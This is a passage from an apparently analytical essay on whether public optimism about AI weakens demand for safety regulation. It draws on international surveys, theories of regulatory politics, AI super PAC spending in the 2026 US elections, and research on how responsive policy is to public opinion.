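If confidence in safeguards creates optimism, that optimism depends on what people believe about the rules, which may differ from what the rules achieve. An AI law that nobody enforces could reassure the public as much as one that regulators apply regularly, just as people who see an inspection certificate in an elevator rarely ask when the inspector last came. The public would then stop asking about enforcement, and the responsible agency would have less reason to hire inspectors or fine companies.

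Many people could make this mistake. In the KPMG survey, 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic, where the European Union's AI Act applies, to 49% in China. Since 43% of all respondents considered the laws and safeguards adequate and only 17% knew of any, at least 26% considered them adequate without knowing of any. Their confidence may be justified, as most people also rely on food safety laws they have never read. But they would be unlikely to notice if enforcement of the AI rules stopped.

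Some publics that are confident about AI may even press for less regulation. Gillespie and colleagues found only four countries where a majority thought there was too much AI regulation: India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In each, at least two thirds of people also considered the existing safeguards adequate.

American evidence counts against the worry that trusting the government to regulate AI makes people less likely to demand regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 people to examine support for slowing AI development and banning certain advanced systems. People who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive of regulation. This makes sense, because people have little reason to demand a law from a government they expect to botch it. But the survey concerned new restrictions in a country with no comprehensive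 federal AI law, so it provides little evidence about whether people keep pressing once a law exists.

The two results are compatible if trust in government can mean believing either that it would regulate AI well or that it already does. The first belief gives people a reason to ask for rules, while the second gives them a reason to stop asking. In Singapore, 81% trust the government to regulate AI, but only 52% consider current laws and safeguards adequate, so many people there could trust the government and still want it to do more. In India, 65% trust the government to regulate AI and 73% consider current laws and safeguards adequate, and complacency about enforcement is a more serious risk.

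## The view that public mood has little effect on AI rules

On this view, a government could write the same AI law whether its public is hopeful or fearful. Feelings about AI may well affect what people want, but their wishes rarely reach the officials who write the rules. Those officials hear every week from companies and campaign groups and worry about foreign rivals, while most voters think about AI policy only occasionally.

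### Who pays for a testing rule

In the 1970s the American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the politics of a rule depends on who bears its costs and who enjoys its benefits. Each can be concentrated in a small group or spread thinly across the population. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes the four possible combinations, and *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) gives Wilson's later names for them. The table applies the four combinations to AI.

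| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release |
| Many | A few | Client politics | A national law that overrides stricter state rules |
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | A rule that AI companies must pay publishers for training data |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Tax-funded AI lessons in every school |

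Under a testing rule, a few companies would pay for the tests, wait for the results and risk having to hold back a product. A three-month delay could cost a company a fortune, so it hires lobbyists. Everyone else would get a slightly lower chance of harm and would never learn which disasters the tests had prevented. A voter gains too little to justify reading the bill, and she would benefit from it even if she left the campaigning to others. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, Melnick traces this point about voters to the economist Mancur Olson, whose theory implies that large groups with small individual stakes will rarely organize.

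Wilson recognized that companies sometimes lose, as when Congress passed car safety laws in the 1960s over the objections of well-organized businesses. Such laws need an "entrepreneur", a politician or campaigner who turns a neglected problem into a public cause, often after a dramatic event. Melnick's example is the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who labeled votes in Congress as pro-consumer or anti-consumer and relied on the press to spread the labels. After Nader roused voters a few times, the threat of doing so again was often enough to sway legislators. Officials may therefore respond to people who aren't paying attention if they fear those people soon will be.

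Also, nobody knows exactly who would gain and lose from AI rules. A company that already tests its models thoroughly might welcome a law that forces its competitors to do the same. Melnick borrows the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for alliances between moral and commercial supporters of a rule. Baptists want bars closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the same because it removes their competition.

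### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, explains how business gets its way when few people are watching. His main finding, in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". According to the review *Quiet politics* (2011), his evidence comes from hostile takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules affect who controls a country's largest companies, but few voters take an interest in them.

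Companies have several advantages in quiet politics that don't depend on bribes or campaign donations. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how politicians defer to companies' expertise and hand issues to expert committees, whose members often work for companies or owe their seats to them. Journalists also rely on businesspeople for explanations.

A testing law would offer many opportunities for this kind of influence. Voters might hear that AI companies must now test their models, but the effect of the law would depend on details few of them would read:

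- which models need testing
- who chooses and pays the testers
- which dangers the tests cover
- what happens when a model fails.

The companies know the most about their models, so officials would ask them for advice on all four. The companies could lose the public argument about whether to have a law and still end up with one that changes little.

Something like this may have happened in the European Union. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties for general-purpose AI models. In December 2023, negotiators dropped most of the duties the European Parliament had proposed. They kept transparency rules, and stricter obligations for models above a computing-power threshold that only GPT-4 met at the time. The group blames technology companies, but governments that wanted their own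 AI industries also had reasons to resist.

The politics behind the first AI laws in US states was also fairly quiet. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Policy entrepreneurs, industries that AI was disrupting, and academics whom both parties trusted did much to shape these laws. Lobbying later became more coordinated and the parties started to divide. The case studies cover only bills that passed, so they can't show why other bills failed.

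Business does much worse on issues the public follows. American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith of well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest lobbying groups, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The issues that unite American businesses are often prominent, which gives politicians an electoral reason to side with voters.

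### Why salience matters more than opinion

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But far fewer picked AI when asked to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on.

| Month | AI among top five priorities, % |
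|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 |
| August 2026 | 11 |
| September 2026 | 16 |
| October 2026 | 21 |

AI rose faster as a priority than any other issue Navigator Research tested in 2026, and it drew level with crime and taxes. But 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. People who choose AI as one of five priorities also won't necessarily base their vote on it.

The same level of public support for AI regulation can put different amounts of pressure on a representative, depending on how salient the issue is to voters. Suppose 66,000 of a district's 100,000 voters want more regulation. If 1% of them would change their vote over it, a representative who opposes regulation risks losing 660 votes, and might hope to win more than that with the industry's campaign money. If 10% would, the representative risks losing 6,600, enough to decide a close race.

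In Navigator's polling, support for more regulation of AI rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026, while the share naming AI as a priority tripled. If Congress becomes more willing to regulate AI, the increase in people naming it as a priority will be a better explanation than the change in opinion. That increase might not lead to testing, though, since those people may be thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

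### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their critics both spent heavily on the 2026 US elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to tracker figures reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

Most of the money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports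 in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

Groups favoring safeguards had spent nearly $28 million by late June, compared with $22 million by groups favoring lighter rules (Fortune 2026), although Wilson's theory would predict that industry would far outspend the other side. A few rich donors can organize even when millions of mildly concerned voters won't. Some of these donors may also be bootleggers in Melnick's sense. Critics accuse Anthropic, for example, of promoting policies that would help its business, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

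The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and ran for Congress. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the tracker's creator, Molly White, argues that one junior member of Congress would have had little effect on AI law, and that a major aim of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. Politicians who get that message may change their positions even if voters' views stay the same.

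The industry became more cautious as public anger about data centers and jobs grew. The two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Groups linked to Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." On the same day, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

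This retreat is what Culpepper's theory predicts, although Graham may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. The data center votes are clearer evidence that the public can beat the industry, but they are weak evidence about testing. A data center's noise and its demand for water and power affect one town, so its residents have a strong reason to organize. A yes-or-no vote also leaves few technical details for lobbyists to settle afterward.

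### Rivals abroad and officials' own aims

Competition with another country gives leaders a reason to discount worry at home. Suppose officials expect a strict testing rule to halve the risk of an AI disaster if a rival country adopts it too, but to reduce the risk by only a tenth if the rival does not. Acting alone would then delay their own companies just as much as acting together but provide a fifth of the protection, however worried voters are. Leaders may also think falling behind is the greater danger, or say it is because the claim is useful to them.

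AI companies and the White House use this argument against state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's claim that a patchwork of state rules would give China an edge. The argument also makes a good election message. A branch of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress (Texas Tribune, 2026). The ad didn't mention AI, only Gober's support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination, and voters who disliked AI couldn't tell from the ad that it was at stake.

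Rivalry between countries is a much better argument against a long pause than against tests that take a few weeks. It applies most directly to the few countries close to the technical frontier, although others may fear losing investment.

That fear can outlast changes of government. In his 2021 article, Culpepper discusses Ireland, where growth depends on investment by American technology companies. Irish governments of different parties have kept taxes favorable to these companies and defended their interests in the European Union. A government that hopes to attract AI companies has a similar reason to regulate them lightly, whether its voters are excited or nervous about AI.

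Officials' own aims can also make rules stricter than the public demands. Wilson thought regulators often act defensively because they dread scandal. DeLong gives the example of drug regulators, who fear approving a harmful drug more than the deaths of patients waiting for a good one. An agency that approved AI models would have the same incentive, since a disaster caused by a model it had approved would be far more visible than the benefits lost by delaying another.

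### Whether campaigners should raise the issue

Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that making voters care about AI can backfire on supporters of safety rules, even if business wins when the public isn't paying attention. Once an AI issue becomes prominent, people blame AI for problems it didn't cause, such as a rise in unemployment, and politicians tie the issue to campaigns they already support, such as opposition to big corporations. Support for AI rules then rises and falls with the economy and those campaigns, regardless of how the risks change.

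Leicht thinks this is especially dangerous for rules on the most powerful models, which need precision. A clumsy law could push companies to use their best models only internally, where the public has less influence over them. A broad coalition can block a bad proposal, as happened with attempts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but its members may not agree on what to do instead. Leicht would prefer experts from industry and the pro-regulation side to reach a compromise before the issue becomes prominent. He accepts that this delays the public's say, but argues that elected representatives are entitled to try a solution first and let voters judge it.

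People who want to make AI a prominent public issue reply that quiet compromise is impossible because companies will spend whatever it takes to avoid rules. Trippenbach and colleagues' call for "policy demand" rests on similar reasoning. Culpepper found that groups with less money could win when they attracted media coverage and public concern. In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* argues that technology money largely lost in 2026, which would make this a good time to raise the issue. Leicht concedes that drawing public attention to AI is a rational response to an industry that opposes every rule, and warns companies that refusing to compromise will bring them worse laws later.

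American environmental law supports both sides. Melnick describes how environmentalists allied with producers of dirty coal in 1977 to require pollution-control equipment that was worse for the economy and the environment than obvious alternatives. This is the kind of imprecision Leicht fears. But environmental rules became broader and stricter over time, even as public attention rose and fell. Reformers had written laws with detailed rules, strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue, so enforcement didn't depend on constant public anger.

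Leicht is probably right that a mass campaign is a poor way to design a test for dangerous models, but one may still be necessary to get a testing law passed. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores makes an early compromise look unlikely, at least with the part of the industry behind the group.

### What this view predicts

As long as AI remains a minor issue for voters, public excitement or nervousness about it should be almost no help in predicting how strict a country's AI rules are. Officials who want control or fear blame could impose strict rules on a calm public, while a government that depends on AI companies or fears a rival could keep its rules weak even if the public is anxious. Statistical studies of responsiveness and a petition experiment test more directly whether officials listen.

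The effect of public mood on AI rules should change once people pay more attention to the issue. If Culpepper is right, rules will move toward what the public wants, first on simple and visible matters such as data centers and only later, if at all, on the details of model testing. If Leicht is right, the rules will become less predictable and follow the public's mood about the economy more closely than its mood about AI.

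## Do optimistic people and countries want less safety regulation?

The first disagreement between the three views is about what optimistic people want. If enthusiasm makes AI seem safe, optimists should want fewer rules than others do, and optimistic countries should want fewer than anxious ones. If people can welcome AI and still want safeguards, optimists should want rules about as much as anyone else. The view that public mood has little effect is compatible with either result, because it is about how officials respond to public demand.

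Polls on this question seem to conflict, partly because wanting AI regulated can mean three things:

1. AI needs rules of some kind.
2. There should be more rules than there are now.
3. Safety should come before innovation.

Pollsters can ask how much AI regulation people want in total, or whether they want more or less than now exists. Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10. A woman in Shanghai thinks China's rules are at 7 and wants them at 7, so she tells a pollster that they are about right. A man in Ohio thinks American rules are at 2 and wants them at 5, so he says the government has done too little. She wants stricter rules than he does, but a poll on the second question would count only him as a supporter of more regulation. This problem affects real comparisons between the two countries, because 69% of Chinese respondents in the KPMG survey considered existing AI laws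 and safeguards adequate, compared with 29% of Americans.

The third question is about priorities for regulation. Someone could want a lot of regulation but want it mainly to help AI companies grow, for example by setting common technical standards.

### Rules of some kind

Most people think AI needs some rules. In the KPMG survey, 70% said so, and Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found strong support in all seven countries they studied. Their survey, run online by Dynata in December 2025, covered 14,239 adults, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average was 5.28, a little above "somewhat agree".

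China had the highest average, at 5.59, and its respondents were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity. India had the lowest, at 4.77, although Indians are almost as excited about AI products as Chinese people. Excitement therefore poorly predicts whether a country's people think AI needs rules. India's low score is consistent with the KPMG survey, in which a majority of Indians thought there was too much AI regulation.

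China's first place may overstate its public's support for regulation. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal in the survey higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to differences in how people use rating scales. Chinese answers also clustered around mild agreement, while Indian answers were spread almost twice as widely. It is safer to conclude that Chinese respondents support regulation about as much as British and American respondents do.

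Lundgren and Tallberg also used the survey to compare people within the same country, holding constant their age, education, income and several attitudes. Those who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than those who saw it as an opportunity. This difference is only about as large as the one between people with high and low education (0.66) or high and low income (0.62). People who could answer three factual questions about AI scored 0.26 points higher than those who could not. Trust in government had no clear effect.

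Support for regulation was lowest among respondents who considered AI neither an opportunity nor a risk, who scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw an opportunity. Perhaps people who expect little from AI see little to regulate. The unadjusted correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was only 0.11, so perceived risk accounts for about 1% of the variation in support.

A German survey found an even weaker link. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people. They used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers help predict which others. Whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity explained practically none of the variation in support for legal requirements for AI. But there was little variation to explain, because about 90% of respondents wanted such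 requirements.

An older survey shows that this combination of optimism and support for regulation isn't new in China. In April 2024, Nick Corvino and a colleague surveyed about 1,000 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University, two of the most selective in the country. 78% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm, and 85% thought the government should regulate it, so at least 63% held both opinions. These students are not typical of China, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

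Agreement is widest on rules that place no burden on users. In Ipsos's spring 2026 survey, 91% of Indonesians, 86% of Chinese respondents and 82% of Americans said that products and services using AI should have to disclose it. The gap between China and the United States was four points on disclosure, compared with 50 on excitement. Americans also broadly support disclosure when AI is used in decisions that affect people's lives. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and 77% said schools should disclose when they use it to evaluate students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with either requirement.

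These results count against the strongest version of the first view, in which enthusiasts see no need for rules. They are weaker evidence about how strict enthusiasts want the rules to be, because someone who wants only a label on chatbots and someone who wants a license for every powerful model can both agree that AI requires regulation.

### More rules than now

American optimists and pessimists differ much more over whether the government has done enough to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 randomly recruited adults from February and March 2026. Respondents said what effect they thought AI would have on the United States over the next ten years, and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it.

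| Expected effect of AI on the country | Respondents | Too little regulation, % | About right, % | Too much, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 84 | 43 | 53 | 4 |
| Somewhat positive | 154 | 47 | 46 | 8 |
| Equally positive and negative | 420 | 57 | 36 | 6 |
| Somewhat negative | 264 | 79 | 14 | 6 |
| Very negative | 292 | 83 | 5 | 12 |

The share saying "too little" is 40 points lower among the most optimistic Americans than among the most pessimistic. The most optimistic group had only 84 people, so its figure could be off by about 14 points either way, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. This is the best evidence that optimists want less additional regulation than other people.

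Very few optimists want to remove rules. They differ from other people almost entirely in being more likely to think the current amount of regulation is about right. The people most likely to say there is "too much" are the most pessimistic. An optimistic public would therefore put less pressure on officials to act, without necessarily giving them a reason to deregulate.

Party loyalty explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Republicans are more hopeful about AI than Democrats and less likely to say that the government has done too little (53% vs. 77%). Even if every optimist were a Republican, we would expect about 53% of them to say "too little", which is more than the 43% and 47% in the table.

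It is harder to tell which attitude causes the other. People may be content with the rules because they feel good about AI, as the affect heuristic suggests. Or they may feel good about AI because they think the government has it under control, in which case the table supports the second view. The center interviewed 1,241 of the same people again in the summer, so an analyst with access to their individual answers could check whether feelings about AI or opinions of the rules tend to change first.

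Navigator Research found a smaller difference in October 2026: 66% of all Americans wanted more regulation of AI, compared with 57% of those who love the technology. The two polls may differ because people can love a technology without expecting it to be good for the country.

Polls of heavy users are weaker evidence about optimists, since many people use AI because it is convenient or their job requires it. Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, nearly as many as in the whole population. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated its survey in June and July, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. But only 29% of the heavy users expected AI to be good for the country, and the same share expected it to be bad. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried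 about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

Heavy users' slightly greater optimism could alone explain why fewer of them than non-users want more regulation. If support for regulation depended only on people's expectations, at the percentages in the table, the gap between the two groups would be about 11 points. The actual gap is eight. There is no sign here that using AI affects support for regulation, apart from its link with optimism.

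The German survey covered a specific set of rules, the European Union's AI Act, which was still being negotiated. In Cremaschi and colleagues' model, 26% of people who strongly agreed that AI would make everyday life easier said the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 39% of those who strongly disagreed. As in the United States, most of the optimists who didn't want stricter rules thought the rules were appropriate, and few thought they were too strict.

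Fear of AI made a bigger difference than hope. Of those who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% said the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. However, only about 23% of the sample had heard of the EU's plans, so most people's answers may reflect their feelings toward AI more than their views of the law.

### Safety before innovation

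A respondent can agree that AI needs regulation without giving anything up. To see what people would choose when they couldn't have everything, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in the same seven-country survey. They showed each respondent nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal had three features, which varied at random:

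- its purpose, either strengthening people's safety against AI harms or strengthening technological innovation in AI
- who would develop the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- whether the rules would be national or international.

One pair of proposals might set national safety rules from the government against international innovation rules from technology firms. Respondents chose the proposal they preferred and then rated both. Because the computer combined the features at random, safety proposals and innovation proposals were similar on average in every other way. Any difference in how often people chose them must come from their purpose.

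A safety purpose raised the chance that people would choose a proposal by about 12 percentage points. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. The 12 points understate the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. When the purposes differed, respondents chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. The preference was similar in all three areas, ranging from 11.8 points in policing to 13.7 in warfare.

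Proposals to strengthen innovation still received average ratings above the midpoint of the seven-point scale, and a safety purpose raised the average rating by only 0.22 points. Respondents seem to have liked both aims and usually chose safety when they had to pick one.

The size of the preference varied much more between countries than general support for regulation did. The table shows both, alongside the excitement and nervousness Ipsos measured in 2026. The last column converts the effect of a safety purpose into the share of choices that went to safety when the two purposes differed.

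| Country | Excited, % (Ipsos, 2026) | Nervous, % (Ipsos, 2026) | AI requires regulation, average from 1 to 7 (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Effect of a safety purpose, points (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Chose safety over innovation, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 29 | 62 | 5.54 | 22.2 | 69 |
| Germany | 37 | 41 | 5.30 | 21.0 | 68 |
| United States | 33 | 64 | 5.40 | 16.8 | 65 |
| South Africa | not compared | not compared | 5.07 | 14.2 | 62 |
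| Brazil | not compared | not compared | 5.28 | 9.3 | 58 |
| India | 79 | 63 | 4.77 | 3.0 | 53 |
| China | 83 | 40 | 5.59 | 1.3 | 51 |

Chinese respondents were the most supportive of regulation and the least inclined to put safety first. Their preference for safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), so chance could plausibly have produced it. The small size of the effect matters more than its lack of statistical significance. About 2,000 Chinese respondents made nine choices each, so the estimate is fairly precise, and the true effect is unlikely to be above three points. The Indian preference also falls just short of significance, but it is less certain because the sample had few people with little education, and the analysis counted some of them as up to 17 people each. Without this weighting, the preference for safety is significant in both countries, though still weaker than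 in the others.

A country's excitement about AI clearly predicts how its people choose between safety and innovation better than its nervousness does. Choices split almost evenly in China and India, while about two thirds went to safety in the three less excited countries. Nervousness is almost no help in predicting the choice, since Indians and Britons are equally nervous but their answers differ by 16 points.

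This is the first view's best result in the comparison between countries, but there are at least three ways to explain the Chinese answers:

- **Priorities.** Chinese respondents may care more about growth than about the harms AI could cause. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest something similar for both China and India, which have large AI sectors and are at earlier stages of development.
- **Satisfaction.** They may think existing rules already deal with safety, so that the next rule should help innovation. The 69% who consider current safeguards adequate make this plausible. By the same reasoning, a family with good locks might spend its next paycheck on a new kitchen without caring any less about burglars.
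- **Control.** They may want the state in charge of AI whatever its purpose. A proposal from government authorities was 10.5 points more likely to win in China than one from technology firms, the largest such preference in any of the seven countries and eight times the effect of safety.

A survey could distinguish the first two by asking people to place both the current rules and the rules they want on the same scale, as in the example of the Shanghai woman and the Ohio man. The experiment would be measuring satisfaction if Chinese respondents wanted strict rules and thought they already had them, and priorities if they wanted loose rules.

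The experiment also compared respondents by their attitudes and social position. Those who saw AI as risky, thought its consequences unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally preferred safety more strongly. Knowledge made little difference to this preference, although it had raised general support for regulation.

Elites, whom Lundgren and Tallberg defined as people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, had a weaker preference for safety. The effect of a safety purpose on their choices was 8.5 points smaller than for people with none of these characteristics, while the effect of government authority was 8.6 points larger. Politicians and senior officials are mostly elites by this definition, so they may underestimate how much the public wants safety first. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their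 main results.

Wording can reverse the apparent preference between safety and innovation. In a survey that Ipsos (2026) ran for Google in 21 countries, 58% preferred to advance science through AI innovation, and 41% preferred to protect affected industries through AI regulation. The question set scientific progress against the protection of industries, and people can reject protection for taxi firms or publishers while still wanting tests for dangerous models. A company that opposed new rules could still present these figures as a public mandate for innovation. The survey did not include China, so it can't confirm or contradict the result there.

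When pollsters mention risks to the public instead, most Americans choose regulation. Rutgers found that 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. A May 2026 Fox News poll asked about protecting the public interest or promoting innovation, and most registered voters put the public interest first (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). This wording favors regulation, since few people want to vote against the public interest. The conjoint experiment is fairer because it described both purposes in similar terms and introduced each topic with both benefits and risks.

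### From optimistic people to optimistic countries

Within the United States, optimists are less likely to want more regulation, while the most optimistic public in the seven-country survey is also among the most supportive of regulation. These findings seem to conflict, but an invented example of two countries with 1,000 people each shows how both can be true. In both countries, support for testing AI models before release is 20 points lower among optimists than among everyone else.

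| | Optimists | Optimists who want testing | Others | Others who want testing | Total who want testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful country | 800 | 528 (66%) | 200 | 172 (86%) | 700 (70%) |
| Anxious country | 300 | 168 (56%) | 700 | 532 (76%) | 700 (70%) |

The hopeful country has 500 more optimists, which alone would lower its support for testing by 10 points. But something else, perhaps greater trust in regulators, a recent scandal or a habit of agreeing with pollsters, raises support by 10 points among optimists and non-optimists alike, so the two effects cancel out. A researcher who compared only the national totals would wrongly conclude that optimism has no effect. Studying only one country would correctly show that optimists want less testing, but it would be a mistake to predict from this that the hopeful country as a whole wants less.

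Optimistic countries could put less weight on safety for reasons unrelated to optimism. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, the two countries with the weakest preference for safety, China and India, are also the only two classed as autocracies by V-Dem, a project that rates political systems. The survey covers only seven countries, too few to separate the effect of optimism from that of political regime. Lower incomes alone are a less likely cause, because Brazil and South Africa are also emerging economies and most choices there favored safety.

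A rough calculation suggests that optimism could explain much, but not all, of the gap between China and Britain. About 51% of Chinese choices and 69% of British ones favored safety, a difference of 18 points, and the share of excited people is 54 points higher in China. For excitement to explain the whole difference, excited people in each country would have to choose safety 34 points less often than other people. In the Annenberg survey, Americans who expected AI to be good for the country were about 23 points less likely than everyone else to say the government had done too little. A gap of that size would explain about two thirds of the difference between China and Britain. The two surveys asked different questions and measured optimism differently, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

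Lundgren and Tallberg's results for elites may also partly reflect differences between countries. Their comparison combines respondents from all seven countries, and high earners make up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, compared with about 13% in Germany, Britain and the United States. Elites in the combined sample are therefore probably more likely than other respondents to be Chinese or Indian, and Chinese respondents showed the same weak preference for safety and strong preference for government authority. The comparison of people who see high and low risks in AI has a similar weakness, because Chinese respondents are unusually likely to see AI as an opportunity. The finding that people who see AI as a risk are 0.63 points more supportive of regulation doesn't have this problem, because it compares people within the same country.

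In the February and March survey, 17% of Americans expected AI to be good for the country and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it. If another 50% of Americans became optimists and adopted the opinions that optimists have now, the share saying "too little" would fall to about 53%, still a majority.

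## Do governments act on what the public wants?

A fall in demand for new AI rules affects policy only if officials notice and care. Political scientists use the term "responsiveness" for the degree to which policy moves in the direction the public wants. Greater public optimism could lead to weaker safety rules if governments are responsive on AI, but may not change the rules otherwise.

### A thermostat for policy

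A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the temperature someone has set, and turns the heating on or off. In the 1990s the American political scientist Christopher Wlezien suggested that voters treat government in much the same way. People have a rough sense of how much of a policy they want. They compare it with what they think they have, and ask for more or less. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, called the difference the public's relative preference:

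Relative preference = desired level of policy − existing level of policy

Officials who want to be reelected move policy toward the level the public wants. People stop asking for more as policy approaches that level, and start asking for less if officials go past it.

Demand for more regulation can therefore fall because people want less of it or because the government has provided more. Imagine two countries where people hold the same range of opinions about how strict AI rules should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. In each, 10% want strictness of 2, 20% want 4, 40% want 6, 20% want 8 and 10% want 10. The first country has light rules, at 2, and the second has strict ones, at 6. Suppose enthusiasm about AI then lowers everyone's desired level by two points in both countries.

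| Country and time | Want more regulation, % | About right, % | Want less, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules, before the enthusiasm | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Strict rules, before the enthusiasm | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Light rules, after the enthusiasm | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Strict rules, after the enthusiasm | 10 | 20 | 70 |

Before the enthusiasm, a pollster would conclude that people in the first country are three times as keen on regulation, although the two publics want exactly the same thing. After the enthusiasm, most people in the country with light rules still want more regulation, but a large majority in the country with strict rules now wants less.

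In British polls, the desired level and the relative preference could easily be confused. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that support for regulating AI reached 80% in Britain in 2022, and that 60% said in another survey a year later that their government was doing too little. The 60% is the share who wanted the government to do more, so the lower figure doesn't show that support for regulation fell by 20 points.

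Wlezien tested whether the public behaves like a thermostat by looking at American government spending. Since 1973, pollsters had asked Americans almost every year whether the country spent too little, too much or about the right amount on defense and on several social programs. He subtracted the "too much" share from the "too little" share, and compared changes in the result with changes in the money Congress approved. When Congress approved more money, support for further increases fell, both for defense and for a combined group of health, education, welfare, cities and the environment. Wlezien also had to allow for changes in how much spending people wanted, so for defense he used the share of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union as a rough measure of the threat they saw.

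That study covers the public's reaction to policy. In their 2010 book *Degrees of Democracy*, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien also examined how policy changes in response to public opinion in the United States, Britain and Canada. They found that spending generally follows opinion, but how closely depends on how salient the issue is and on the country's political institutions.

AI rules are harder for the public to track than a defense budget, which is a single number that newspapers report every year. No such number exists for the strictness of AI rules, and most people in the KPMG survey didn't know of any AI rules in their country. Wlezien expected the public to react to policy only where information about it was easy to find. People who can't tell how strict the rules are may keep asking for more after the government has acted. Politicians would then get little credit for adopting the rules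 people wanted, or blame for repealing them.

### How often American policy follows opinion

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They concluded that opinion often caused policy to change, and affected policy more than policy affected opinion. But they warned against assuming that government generally responds to the public.

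In later summaries of this and similar research, policy matched public opinion in about two thirds of cases. That is less impressive than it sounds, since policy that went up or down at random would move in the public's direction about half the time. The agreement could also arise because rich people and lobbyists persuade the government to do something that most other people happen to want too.

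Benjamin Page later helped test that possibility, and the result was much less favorable to democracy than his earlier work. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favored a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, where households earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also counted how many powerful interest groups supported and opposed the change, then checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

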